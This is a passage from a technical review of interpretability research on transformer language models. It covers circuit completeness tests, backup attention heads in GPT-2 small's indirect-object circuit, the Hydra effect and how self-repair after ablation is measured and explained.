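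The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. With everything outside it mean-ablated, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. To test completeness, they removed the same circuit heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. Every incompleteness score was small when they removed heads at random, and again when they removed whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers.

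Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads, K, whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ most. Starting with an empty K, they repeatedly sampled some heads from the circuit and added the one that raised the incompleteness score most. This greedy search found scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the normal logit difference. The circuit and the model could therefore perform almost equally well when intact but very differently after losing the same heads. The sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the sets had in common. The score also does not show whether the components missing from the circuit were active duplicates or backups, since both can keep working in the full model.

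A simpler circuit, which omitted the backup name movers and the heads that lower the right name's score, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the circuit showed that the circuit was incomplete, because the model then did much better. So a circuit's good performance in isolation is poor evidence that it includes everything the model uses.

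The minimality results show how much a head's apparent importance depends on which other heads are present. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing head 8.10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. For two of the backup name movers, removing the head changed the logit difference by only 0.04, about 1% of the normal value, even with the best set of other heads that Wang and colleagues found to remove first. The minimality score ignores the direction of the change, so a head can also pass if removing it raises the logit difference. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 gone, removing the third, head 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. This is consistent with the negative uniqueness that Aghilar and colleagues found for the same head.

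### Removing a whole circuit

Because testing every subset of a circuit is impractical, many researchers now use a simpler test of completeness, in which they remove the entire circuit and check whether the model fails. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of 75 circuits in the Pythia family of models, and to 0.44% for the other six, so no full duplicate can have been working outside those circuits. However, Chen and colleagues' analysis of gates implies that an incomplete circuit can also pass this test. If a circuit includes only one input to each AND gate, removing it will cause complete failure, even though it omits components that the task requires.

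Another approach is to remove the circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this in four models, for circuits that process information about whether something is alive. The second search found almost nothing that could perform the task. This is evidence against a compact duplicate, but both searches used the same gradient-based method, which could have missed a function spread over many weak connections.

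Ablating a larger group can also reveal what a narrower ablation missed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026, not the Wang of the IOI study) gave GPT-2 small sequences of random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model predicts the copy much better than the original because it can look back at the original. Mean-ablating the model's five induction heads removed 60.8% of this advantage. Ablating these five and 25 other heads removed 94.7%, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of 30 heads. The other 25 heads have little effect individually, and the paper concludes that they contain redundant machinery. However, the experiment compares total effects and does not track what each head contributed before the ablation, so the 25 heads may equally include backups that become active only when the induction heads are removed.

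### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Even a joint ablation tests components only on the inputs the researcher chose. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested, as in "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a model could learn to check the nesting or just compare the numbers. Strings such as "())(()", which have equal numbers but improper nesting, were absent from training. A model's answers on these strings show which rule it follows.

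The researchers then made every attention head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average on familiar kinds of string, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial and went in both directions. Models with one type of head that tracked nesting became worse at rejecting improperly nested strings, while models with another type became better. Across models, the correlation between the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings was just 0.24.

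Li and colleagues suggest that models may have many redundant circuits that compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on others, but they did not isolate such circuits. A simpler possibility is that a model could lose its ability to check nesting without losing any accuracy on familiar strings. Comparing the numbers of opening and closing parentheses gives the right answer on all of those strings, and equal attention to every token is enough to make that comparison.

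On either explanation, the small loss on familiar inputs supports a claim about those inputs only, and the models may still have had a use for their attention patterns. Li and colleagues therefore treat a negative ablation result as weak evidence against a proposed mechanism. Testing on unfamiliar inputs does not always reveal a hidden dependence, however. In a second experiment, 59 language models that turned statements into questions had heads that picked out the main auxiliary verb. Ablating these heads left accuracy on familiar sentences unchanged and changed average accuracy on unfamiliar ones by less than one percentage point. This makes it less likely that the models needed the heads for this task, though a duplicate that works on both kinds of sentence would produce the same result.

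## Backup heads that take over after a removal

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small while checking their circuit for missing heads. The circuit had several heads for most jobs, so their first search might have missed some name movers. To find out, they ablated the three known name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, at once.

They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This average still reflects what those sentences share, such as the head outputting a name, but it no longer favours Mary over John. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18.

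### Path patching

To see which heads were now producing the name, they repeated the search that had led them to the name movers. They call the method path patching. It measures how much one component affects another along chosen routes through the network. The researcher picks a sender (the head under test), a receiver (the place where its influence might arrive), an original sentence and an altered one, which here contains three unrelated names. The procedure is as follows:

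1. Run the model on both sentences and store every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the altered sentence. Hold every other head at its stored output from the original sentence, and let the MLP layers and normalisation steps recompute.
3. Record the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original sentence once more with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

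Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 blocks every route through them, which an ordinary ablation would leave open. If the receiver is the final state of the residual stream, the result is close to the sender's direct effect on the answer. If the receiver is a head, a researcher can trace the circuit backwards. Wang and colleagues found the heads that steer the name movers' attention this way. They used the name movers' queries as receivers and averaged each effect over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A query is the vector that a head computes at the current position and compares with earlier positions to set its attention.

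With the name movers ablated, the search found that the main contributors were heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly. Head 10.7, which normally lowers the logit difference, now raised it.

### The eight heads and what they did before

Wang and colleagues excluded the heads that already had another role in the circuit and kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%. They called these backup name mover heads. They describe the choice as arbitrary, but report that the exact selection makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour. They then examined the intact model to see what the eight heads normally did.

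| Heads | Behaviour in the intact model, with Mary as the right answer |
|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Resemble the name movers in what they attend to and write |
| 10.2, 11.9 | Attend equally to Mary and to the first mention of John, and copy both |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first mention of John, and copies John |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second mention of John, and seems to track the subjects of clauses |

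Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 in two ways. In the main text, they say it copies the second mention of John, while in the appendix they say it "writes negatively". If they mean that the head lowers John's logit, that would explain why it helps the right answer. They say they did not investigate this variety of behaviour thoroughly.

Some of these heads were therefore active in the intact model without increasing the logit difference. Copying Mary and John equally leaves that difference unchanged, so a head whose contribution is near zero on this measure may still be active.

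Two of the eight backup heads, 9.0 and 9.7, could not have reacted to the ablation. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so ablating 9.6 and 9.9 cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 output, and neither can ablating 10.0, which is in a later layer. Their measured effect can change only because later MLP layers and the final normalisation process the same output differently. These two heads are better described as weak contributors that were already active before the ablation. The four heads in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9 but not to the loss of 10.0, and only the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three.

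### How much the backups take over

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), whose method recovered most of the eight backup heads, also measured how the heads' contributions shift when the name movers are removed. It used zero ablation and a single sentence template. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a loss of 11%. The table gives each group's total direct effect on the logit difference before and after the removal.

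| Group | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The columns do not add up to the logit difference, because MLP layers and other parts of the model also contribute. If the rest of the model had not reacted, removing the name movers would have reduced the logit difference almost to zero. Instead, it made up about 2.24 of the 2.52 that the name movers had contributed. The backups gained 1.11, only about half of that. The other heads together gained slightly more, partly because heads that had been lowering the right name's logit stopped doing so.

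The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not fully dormant. They also attended to the right name before any ablation, with an average weight of 0.19, compared with 0.03 for other heads. Head 10.6, a typical case, gave the right name 0.29 of its attention in the intact model, yet its direct effect was only 0.07. After the removal, its direct effect rose to 0.21.

The backups respond gradually rather than switching on at a threshold. When the researchers weakened the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the backups' outputs grew to 4%, 8%, 11% and 15% above their normal size. The backups' direct effect roughly tripled even though their outputs grew by only 15%, which suggests that these heads were already writing to the residual stream at nearly full strength and that the ablation mainly changed what they wrote.

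To test whether the backups' rise in direct effect mattered for the answer, the researchers ablated the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups' response supports the answer, although the loss is only about half of the 1.11 they had gained in direct effect. Other components probably compensated for part of the loss.

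### What sets them off

The model's weights stay fixed, so a backup head can behave differently only if its input changes. Later heads compute their queries from the residual stream, which includes the name movers' output, so the name movers can influence where those heads attend.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined this influence in the weights of GPT-2 small. For each of 141 names, they calculated what a name mover would write after attending to that name. They then built a later head's query from that output, calculated how the head would score all 141 names, and found the copied name's rank. A median rank near 1 would mean that the later head attends to names the name mover has copied, and a median near 141 would mean that it avoids them.

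Backup heads tended to avoid names that the name movers had copied. So in the intact model, a name mover that writes "Mary" reduces the backups' attention to Mary. Ablating that name mover makes the backups attend to Mary more, and because they copy what they attend to, they raise the logit for "Mary". By contrast, the heads that lower the correct name's logit attend more to a name that the name movers have copied.

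This simplified calculation considers one name at a time and ignores the query and key biases. It also does not show which part of the name movers' output the backups respond to. An obvious candidate is the direction in the residual stream that raises Mary's logit. If so, the backups would attend less to Mary because an earlier head had already predicted her name.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by intervening on the later heads' queries. They ablated the name movers and head 10.7, then split the resulting change in the residual stream into two parts, one along the direction for the predicted name and one perpendicular to it. They passed one part at a time into the later heads' queries, keeping the normalisation scale fixed. For most backups, leaving out the part along the name's direction made little difference to their contribution.

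McDougall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a second test, in which they added increasing amounts of head 9.9's output to the stream from which a later head computes its query. Adding only the part along the predicted name's direction did not steadily reduce the backups' attention to that name, as it should have if the name were the signal. They conclude that the perpendicular part must carry important information, but they do not know what it represents. Researchers therefore know that the name movers' output reduces the backups' attention, but not which feature of the output does so.

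### A role, or a product of the task?

The name "backup" suggests that these heads exist to take over for others. Wang and colleagues speculated that they result from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They may instead be ordinary name-copying heads that contribute little on IOI sentences because earlier heads have usually copied the name already.

Rushing and Nanda support this second view with two observations, though without figures. In the intact model, the backup heads sometimes move names on more general text. They also begin to move names on the IOI task when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

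The second observation shows that the backups need nothing from the layers in between to take over. But Rushing and Nanda note that moving the earlier stream forward is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer between the two points, so the transplanted stream also lacks the name movers' output. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of receiving the right input from the effect of losing the signal that suppresses the backups' attention.

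The weights give independent evidence that the backups can copy names. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiplied each head's output weights by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. The product gives a score for every pair of tokens, which estimates how strongly the head promotes one token after attending to the other. A head counts as copying names if the token it promotes most after attending to a name tends to be that same name. This test picked out all three name movers in GPT-2 small and 21 other heads, including six of the eight backups. Many heads in this model can therefore copy names, but the test does not show when they will.

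Even so, the intact model contains signs of which heads will take over. Without ablating the name movers, *Conditional Co-Ablation* selected heads that attend to the right name and copy names. The three with the largest direct effect were the known name movers. Five others had a weak direct effect, and three of these were among the original eight. After the name movers were removed, preventing these five from responding reduced the logit difference by 0.51, compared with 0.13 for similar heads from the same layers. So the backups are not just the heads that happened to score highest after one particular ablation.

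A head that is a backup on one task may be a main head on another. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, tested GPT-2 small on invented three-word titles such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper", for which the right acronym is WVZ. They replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt in which the word supplying the next letter was different. Four heads (8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4) mattered for all three letters. Head 10.10, a backup on the IOI task, is therefore a main contributor here, as is the name mover 9.9. Similarly, *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that two tasks in the larger GPT-2 medium rely on the same mover heads to different degrees.

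Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines an estimate of the answer held in the residual stream. If the stream contains a signal that a name needs to be moved, the first head that can move it does, and its output reduces the need for later heads to do the same. Ablating that head leaves the signal in place, so a later head moves the name instead. Under this hypothesis, the model can compensate without a mechanism designed to handle failures.

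The name movers' suppression of the backups fits this hypothesis. So does head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, which suppresses itself. The more of its output Rushing and Nanda added back into its input, the more its direct effect fell. They also list evidence against the hypothesis. Induction heads and the heads that attend to the preceding token do not seem to have backups, though this is only an informal observation. Circuits with several dependent steps, such as the one that steers the name movers' attention, are also hard to repeat layer after layer. The hypothesis may therefore apply to little beyond simple copying.

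The evidence suggests that "backup" describes a head's relation to other heads on a particular task. The head does respond to the ablation of other heads, but on another text it may do the same job with those heads intact.

### What this means for claims of use

Ablating the name movers alone greatly understates their part in the computation, since it reduces the logit difference by only 5% or 11%, depending on the experiment. Holding the eight backup heads at their normal outputs during the ablation increases the reduction to about 0.85, a third of the logit difference. This is far below the name movers' combined direct effect of 2.52, because the other heads can still change their outputs in response.

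The backup heads look unimportant when ablated one at a time in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by how much removing each one changed the output, and none of the eight backups was in the top 20. Removing a backup lowered the logit difference by 0.05 on average. With the name movers already removed, the average drop doubled to 0.10, while for randomly chosen heads it stayed near 0.01. Ablating the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

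Of the three senses of "used", contribution applies most clearly to the name movers, and dependence applies only weakly. None of these experiments tests whether the name movers could in turn replace other heads.

The fallback sense fits the backup heads best, but they restore only about half of what the model recovers, and heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot change their output in response to the removal. As a group, the backups also contribute a little in the intact model, although the output hardly depends on any one of them. Whether GPT-2 small uses head 10.10 therefore depends partly on the task. It is one of the main heads for acronyms, but for indirect objects it matters mostly when the name movers are missing.

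## The Hydra effect and the measurement of self-repair

The backup heads appeared in one small model performing one narrow task. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a much larger model recalling facts. It had 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and followed the design of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla language model. They called the behaviour the Hydra effect, after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads whenever someone cut one off. They concede that the name is not quite accurate, since sometimes only one head grows in importance, and the growth usually makes up for only part of the loss.

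### Ablating whole layers

The prompts were 1,209 unfinished statements from the Counterfact dataset, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For each prompt, McGrath and colleagues tracked the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary so that a uniform shift in all the logits would not count as a change.

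"The Hydra Effect" then measures each layer's direct effect and its total effect. To measure the total effect, it uses resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output at the last token with the layer's output on another prompt from the dataset. The results varied a lot from one replacement to another, so the paper averages the effects over 15 alternative prompts. On average, the replacements brought the layer's own contribution close to zero.

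For most prompts and layers, the total loss from ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the late layers, so in earlier layers the direct effect was of little use for predicting how much damage ablation would do.

To find what had made up the difference, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer during the ablation. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 substantially raised the contribution of attention layer 20 but hardly changed those of the other attention layers. Many of the later MLP layers, which had been lowering the logit of the top token, now lowered it less.

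The other attention layers may have been using information from layer 18 even though they stayed steady when it was ablated. McGrath and colleagues point out that layer 20 may have replaced the missing information as well as the missing contribution to the logit, in which case the layers after it would not be expected to change. Distinguishing this from the possibility that the other layers used nothing from layer 18 would require ablating several layers at once.

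### The compensatory effect

To measure the response across all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects. They call the sum the compensatory effect:

compensatory effect = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

The compensatory effect of ablating a layer is the sum of the resulting changes in what later layers contribute directly to the logit. When the ablated layer is an attention layer, the sum includes the MLP layer of the same pair, which comes after it. Ignoring the final rescaling of the stream, the logit changes by the compensatory effect minus the direct effect that the ablation removed. Suppose a layer contributes 2.0 to a logit. After its ablation, later attention layers contribute 0.8 more and later MLP layers lower the logit by 0.6 less. The compensatory effect is 1.4, so the logit falls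 by 0.6 instead of 2.0.

McGrath and colleagues calculated both quantities for every layer and prompt, and fitted a straight line relating them at each attention layer. The relation depended on depth:

- Early layers had almost no direct effect, so there was little for later layers to compensate for.
- At middle layers, the later layers together restored about 70% of the lost logit.
- The relation was closest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance.
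- Very late layers had little besides their direct effect, since few layers remained that could respond.

The 92% measures how closely the response tracked the size of the layer's direct effect across prompts, not the share of the loss that the model recovered. The slope of the line gives that share, and it was below one at every layer past layer 13, so repair was incomplete there.

Attention layers provided more of the response to early ablations, but by layer 22 the MLP layers' response was the better predictor. At layer 23, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the top token's logit less than before. The 92% therefore does not mainly reflect one attention layer compensating for another. The model's compensation was most regular at a depth where the Hydra effect in the strict sense had almost disappeared.

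McGrath and colleagues conclude that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. But the repair is incomplete, so within any one of these layers, a larger direct effect still tends to mean a larger loss. Comparisons between layers are less reliable. If the model compensates for 70% of one layer's direct effect, that layer can look less important than a layer with half the direct effect and no repair.

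### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a large intervention, and factual prompts are a special kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual attention heads on text from The Pile, the Pythia models' training dataset. They tested three Pythia models, two sizes of GPT-2 and Llama-7B, using a million tokens for most of them. They tracked the logit of the actual next token, whether or not the model gave it the highest probability.

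Their measure compares the change in this logit with the change in the head's own contribution:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, self-repair was 0.3. The same head could produce quite different results on other tokens:

| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components did worse (downstream breakage) |
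| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection |

The signs reverse for a head that lowers the logit. If its direct effect is −0.5, removing it should raise the logit by 0.5. If the logit rises by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so a negative value here indicates compensation.

Self-repair is close to the compensatory effect, but it also includes changes in the final normalisation. These changes matter in Pythia-1B, where each attention layer runs in parallel with its MLP layer, so no other component comes after the heads in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for many of these heads, and only the normalisation could have produced it.

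Many heads in the later layers of all these models showed self-repair on average. Self-repair like the Hydra effect therefore also occurs outside factual recall, in more than one model family, and when single heads rather than whole layers are removed. As in the Chinchilla model, the repair was incomplete, and ablating a head usually left a small but noticeable loss.

Both measures capture only the direct contribution to one logit. A later head could restore information that other components need without contributing directly to that logit, and neither measure would count this as repair. Rushing and Nanda call this focus on direct effects a strong limitation of their work.

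### Variation between tokens

The amount of self-repair varies widely from token to token, which the averages do not show. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, 22.11 and 20.6, clearly showed self-repair on average, but on some tokens there was hardly any. On others the repair exceeded the original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For the other two heads, 23.1 and 20.14, there was no clear relation between the direct effect and the change in the logit.

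Smaller ablations did not give cleaner results than ablating entire layers, although Rushing and Nanda had suspected that whole-layer ablation caused the poor correlations in the Chinchilla model. A rule such as "late heads are repaired by 70%" does not hold across individual heads.

The variation also makes it hard to state self-repair as a percentage. If a head has a direct effect of 0.01 on some token and the logit happens to rise by 0.1 after the ablation, the self-repair is 0.11, or 1,100% of the direct effect. A few such tokens can dominate an average. To address this, Rushing and Nanda selected tokens on which the head had a high direct effect and, for some calculations, limited each percentage to between 0 and 100. These choices make the averages more stable but also affect their values, so any single figure for how much a model repairs itself is best treated as approximate.

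Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation and follows no simple rule. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that some of the apparent irregularity comes from the ablation, because the same procedure disturbs the model by different amounts on different inputs.

They worked with pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false, and asked four models for a verdict on each. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. If a researcher overwrites such a neuron with the value v, the dose is

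λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value from the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2. If the values are 2.2 and 1.8 instead, setting it to zero is a dose of −10. Both are zero ablation, but the second disturbance is far larger relative to the difference between the neuron's values on the true and false statements.

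When the dose was controlled, the contributions of 68 out of 81 downstream neurons and other small units reliably rose or fell with it. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

This is good evidence that uneven doses add to the noise, but it doesn't show that they account for most of it. The lines describe averages over several hundred pairs of statements, so individual pairs may still vary a lot around them. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines on a single task and claim a straight line only for doses between −1 and 1, and ordinary ablations can easily fall outside that range. Ordinary text usually has no matching opposite prompt, which is needed to calculate a dose.

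### Incomplete repair and circuit discovery

Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than it may seem. A researcher looking for a circuit only has to decide which components belong to it, and doesn't need the exact size of each one's effect. A few components also matter far more than the rest. McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated ablation to retain some signal as long as compensation stays below 100%.

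Suppose that four components have effects of 3, 1, 0.02 and 0.01 without any repair, and that a researcher keeps those above 0.1. If the model repairs 70% of each loss, the measured effects are 0.9, 0.3, 0.006 and 0.003, and the researcher still keeps the same two. But a fifth component with an effect of 0.2 would now measure 0.06 and drop out. More generally, when the model repairs a fraction r of the loss, a component needs an original effect of more than

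threshold / (1 − r)

to be kept. At 70% repair, this is about 3.3 times the threshold. The argument therefore works if few components fall between the threshold and 3.3 times the threshold.

Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that it can fail for borderline components, especially if the degree of repair differs between them, and that repair may be complete on some narrow tasks. Repair is nearly complete on the IOI task, where the total effect of removing the three name movers was only 11% of their combined direct effect. A search that removed them as a group would therefore need a threshold nine times lower than one based on their direct effects. The name movers' direct effects are so large that the search would probably find them even without a lower threshold, but it would miss a moderately important group.

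In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the direct effect of head 10.6 rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after the name movers were removed. A researcher who counted only heads with a direct effect above 0.1 would leave head 10.6 out of the circuit in the intact model and include it after the removal. The two results differ because the head's contribution changes, not because of measurement error, so the researcher has to say which condition the circuit is meant to describe.

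The argument is weakest when importance is spread over many components that can compensate for one another. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports on small transformers trained to sort, using ten random seeds. Ablating single components from a selected group lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, but ablating the whole group together lowered it by 43.8. In one run, the single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, while the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. A search that keeps only components with individual effects above a threshold could have rejected every member of a group the model depended on.

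The result also varied greatly between runs. The joint ablation lowered performance by only 10 points in one run and 14 in another. Models with the same design and task can therefore differ considerably in how well single ablations reflect what they depend on, and a researcher cannot assume that the repair found in one model will be the same in another.

### Dropout and damage during training

McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that training would produce a language model that copes with the removal of layers. Nobody removes layers during ordinary use, so any capacity devoted to surviving ablation would seem to be wasted.

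Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as a cause of self-repair, since a network that regularly loses random parts during training would benefit from developing substitutes for them. McGrath and colleagues regard their results as disproving this, because they found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or random skipping of layers. Their finding shows that dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, but leaves open whether it increases self-repair in models such as GPT-2, whose developers used it.

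Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, provide indirect evidence that dropout might contribute to self-repair. They trained several versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with and without dropout, and then tried to change the facts stored in them. An editing method that alters the weights succeeded slightly more often in models without dropout, while a method that alters the activity worked equally well in both. They hypothesize that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to overwrite. However, they did not ablate components to look for the copies, and if the copies are all active, this would be redundancy rather than one component responding to the loss of another.

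A similar pattern appears when the input is damaged. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on intact number sequences. The models could often continue a sequence correctly even when some of its numbers were missing or wrong. Averaged over layers, ablating half or even all of the heads in one layer made little difference to this ability. Some robustness had therefore developed without exposure to damage, but further training on moderately corrupted sequences increased it greatly. Accuracy had fallen to 50% when 40% of positions were corrupted, and after this training it fell that far only when 90% were. Garg and Beck consider recovery from bad inputs related to self-repair but distinct from it, so the comparison is only suggestive.

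McGrath and colleagues suggest that training itself might be another source of damage. Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, some of which might accidentally break a component. A model that could work without that component would then have an advantage during training, even if the ability were useless afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and emphasise that it is conjecture.

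Some training runs do suffer setbacks. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) followed how Pythia models learn grammatical agreement. In six runs of Pythia-410M, the head that mattered most for the task changed, which shows that one head can take over a task from another during training. In the runs with setbacks, the mechanism temporarily became less concentrated. But one of these runs lost much of its ability to handle agreement, so whatever spare capacity it had was not enough. After the models had learned the task, the mechanism also generally became sparser, which is the opposite of what one would expect if training strongly favoured spare components.

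Duplicate heads can also form for reasons unrelated to damage. In the small transformer in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), many second-layer heads became induction heads during the same training run. Removing any one of them barely affected performance, with the largest drop, 1%, coming from the strongest head. When only one second-layer head was active throughout training, the model still learned the task, but more slowly. Having several heads seems to speed up learning, which could explain why the model develops more than it needs. This accounts for duplicates that are already active better than it accounts for a head that contributes more only after another is removed.

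Spare capacity may be a precondition for either. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) compared GPT-2 and BERT with smaller models trained to imitate them. The smaller models relied much more heavily on individual components, and many single ablations destroyed their performance on a number-sequence task. Since they differed from the originals in both size and training method, the comparison can't show which difference caused this reliance.

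The final stage of training may also affect self-repair. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tested successive versions of OLMo-2-1B, an open model, on the IOI task. Throughout the main stage of training, the circuit's necessity score was between 50% and 70%. After a short final stage with selected data and a falling learning rate, it was between 9% and 13%. The model may have become better at compensating for the circuit's removal. But removing a few random components from this model also did substantial damage, which makes a comparison with random removals less informative. The data and the learning rate also changed together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

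A more direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without dropout and measure self-repair in both at regular intervals.

### Iterative inference and side effects

The iterative inference hypothesis holds that each layer refines an estimate of the answer. It does not assume that the model was damaged during training. Rushing and Nanda note that models can remain fairly accurate without their final layer, as one would expect if the answer builds up gradually.

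*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, cites self-repair as support for the hypothesis. Self-repair is reasonable evidence that layers refine an estimate, but using the hypothesis to explain why self-repair occurs would then be circular, so that explanation needs independent evidence. The head in GPT-2 medium that suppresses itself provides some. But when Rushing and Nanda added the output of other heads back into those heads' own input, their direct effect increased, which the hypothesis does not predict.

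Patrawala, Feng and colleagues provide better evidence in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). In five of seven model families, they found that each layer's output tends to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's output. To test whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input up or down. The opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the contribution entirely, the later layer's output often pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, which restored part of it. This happened mostly in early layers.

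This behaviour is learned. OLMo 7B showed no consistent opposition between layers after 5% of training, but opposition had appeared in the middle layers by 21% and continued to strengthen. Ordinary training can therefore produce layers that adjust to the output of earlier layers, but there is no evidence that the purpose of this adjustment is to survive a failure.

Opposition between layers can't be the whole explanation of self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues found none in GPT-2, the model with the best-documented backup heads. They suggest that the reason may be dropout, which is part of the design of GPT-2 and of Microsoft's Phi models. Dropout would then hinder this form of adjustment rather than cause it. The opposition also occurs between neighbouring layers, whereas in the Chinchilla example layer 20 made up for layer 18. Patrawala and colleagues also caution that removing a whole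 contribution puts the model in a state that never normally occurs, so the restoration may have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda raise that concern about ablation in general. They had at first assumed that self-repair was intentional. After finding that normalisation produced part of the effect, they suggested that many cases may be uninteresting consequences of forcing the model into an unnatural state. Ahmad and colleagues go further, arguing that compensation is always present in the intact model. On their account, some later components continuously oppose an earlier signal, and ablating the signal's source merely lifts that opposition. They found the same response in the base versions of their four models, so instruction tuning had not created it.

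A retraining experiment in GPT-2 small suggests that such opposition can persist even when it works against the model's training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) describes training the model on altered IOI data until it strongly preferred the repeated name, with the average logit difference falling from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers now promoted John instead of Mary, and the heads that had lowered Mary's logit now lowered John's. This would be expected if these heads oppose whichever name earlier heads have copied, as McDougall and colleagues found, though the paper calls it counterintuitive.

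This kind of constant opposition between components explains how a model can compensate as soon as a researcher intervenes, without having to detect a fault, but not why training produces so many components that work against one another.

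## Self-repair without a replacement

Ablating a component often lowers the score by less than the component's direct effect, even when no other component takes over its job. This can happen because a later component that was lowering the score stops doing so, or because the final normalisation enlarges the remaining contributions.

### Suppression that stops with its target

In an example from Rushing and Nanda, an early component A adds x to a logit. A later component B responds to A's output by subtracting 0.7x, so together they add 0.3x. If a researcher ablates A, B's subtraction also stops. The logit falls by 0.3x rather than by A's direct effect of x, so the measured self-repair is 0.7x.

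Researchers call B's behaviour erasure, and its disappearance anti-erasure. Anti-erasure requires B to respond to A. If an earlier component instead caused A to raise the logit and B to lower it, ablating A would leave B's subtraction in place, and the logit would fall by the full x.

The table sets x to 2 and compares this kind of suppression with a backup that makes up for the same amount.

| | B is a backup | B suppresses A's signal |
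|---|---|---|
| A's contribution in the intact model | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B's contribution in the intact model | 0 | −1.4 |
| B's contribution after A is ablated | 1.4 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Loss from ablating B alone | 0 | −1.4 (a gain) |
| Loss from ablating both | 2.0 | 0.6 |

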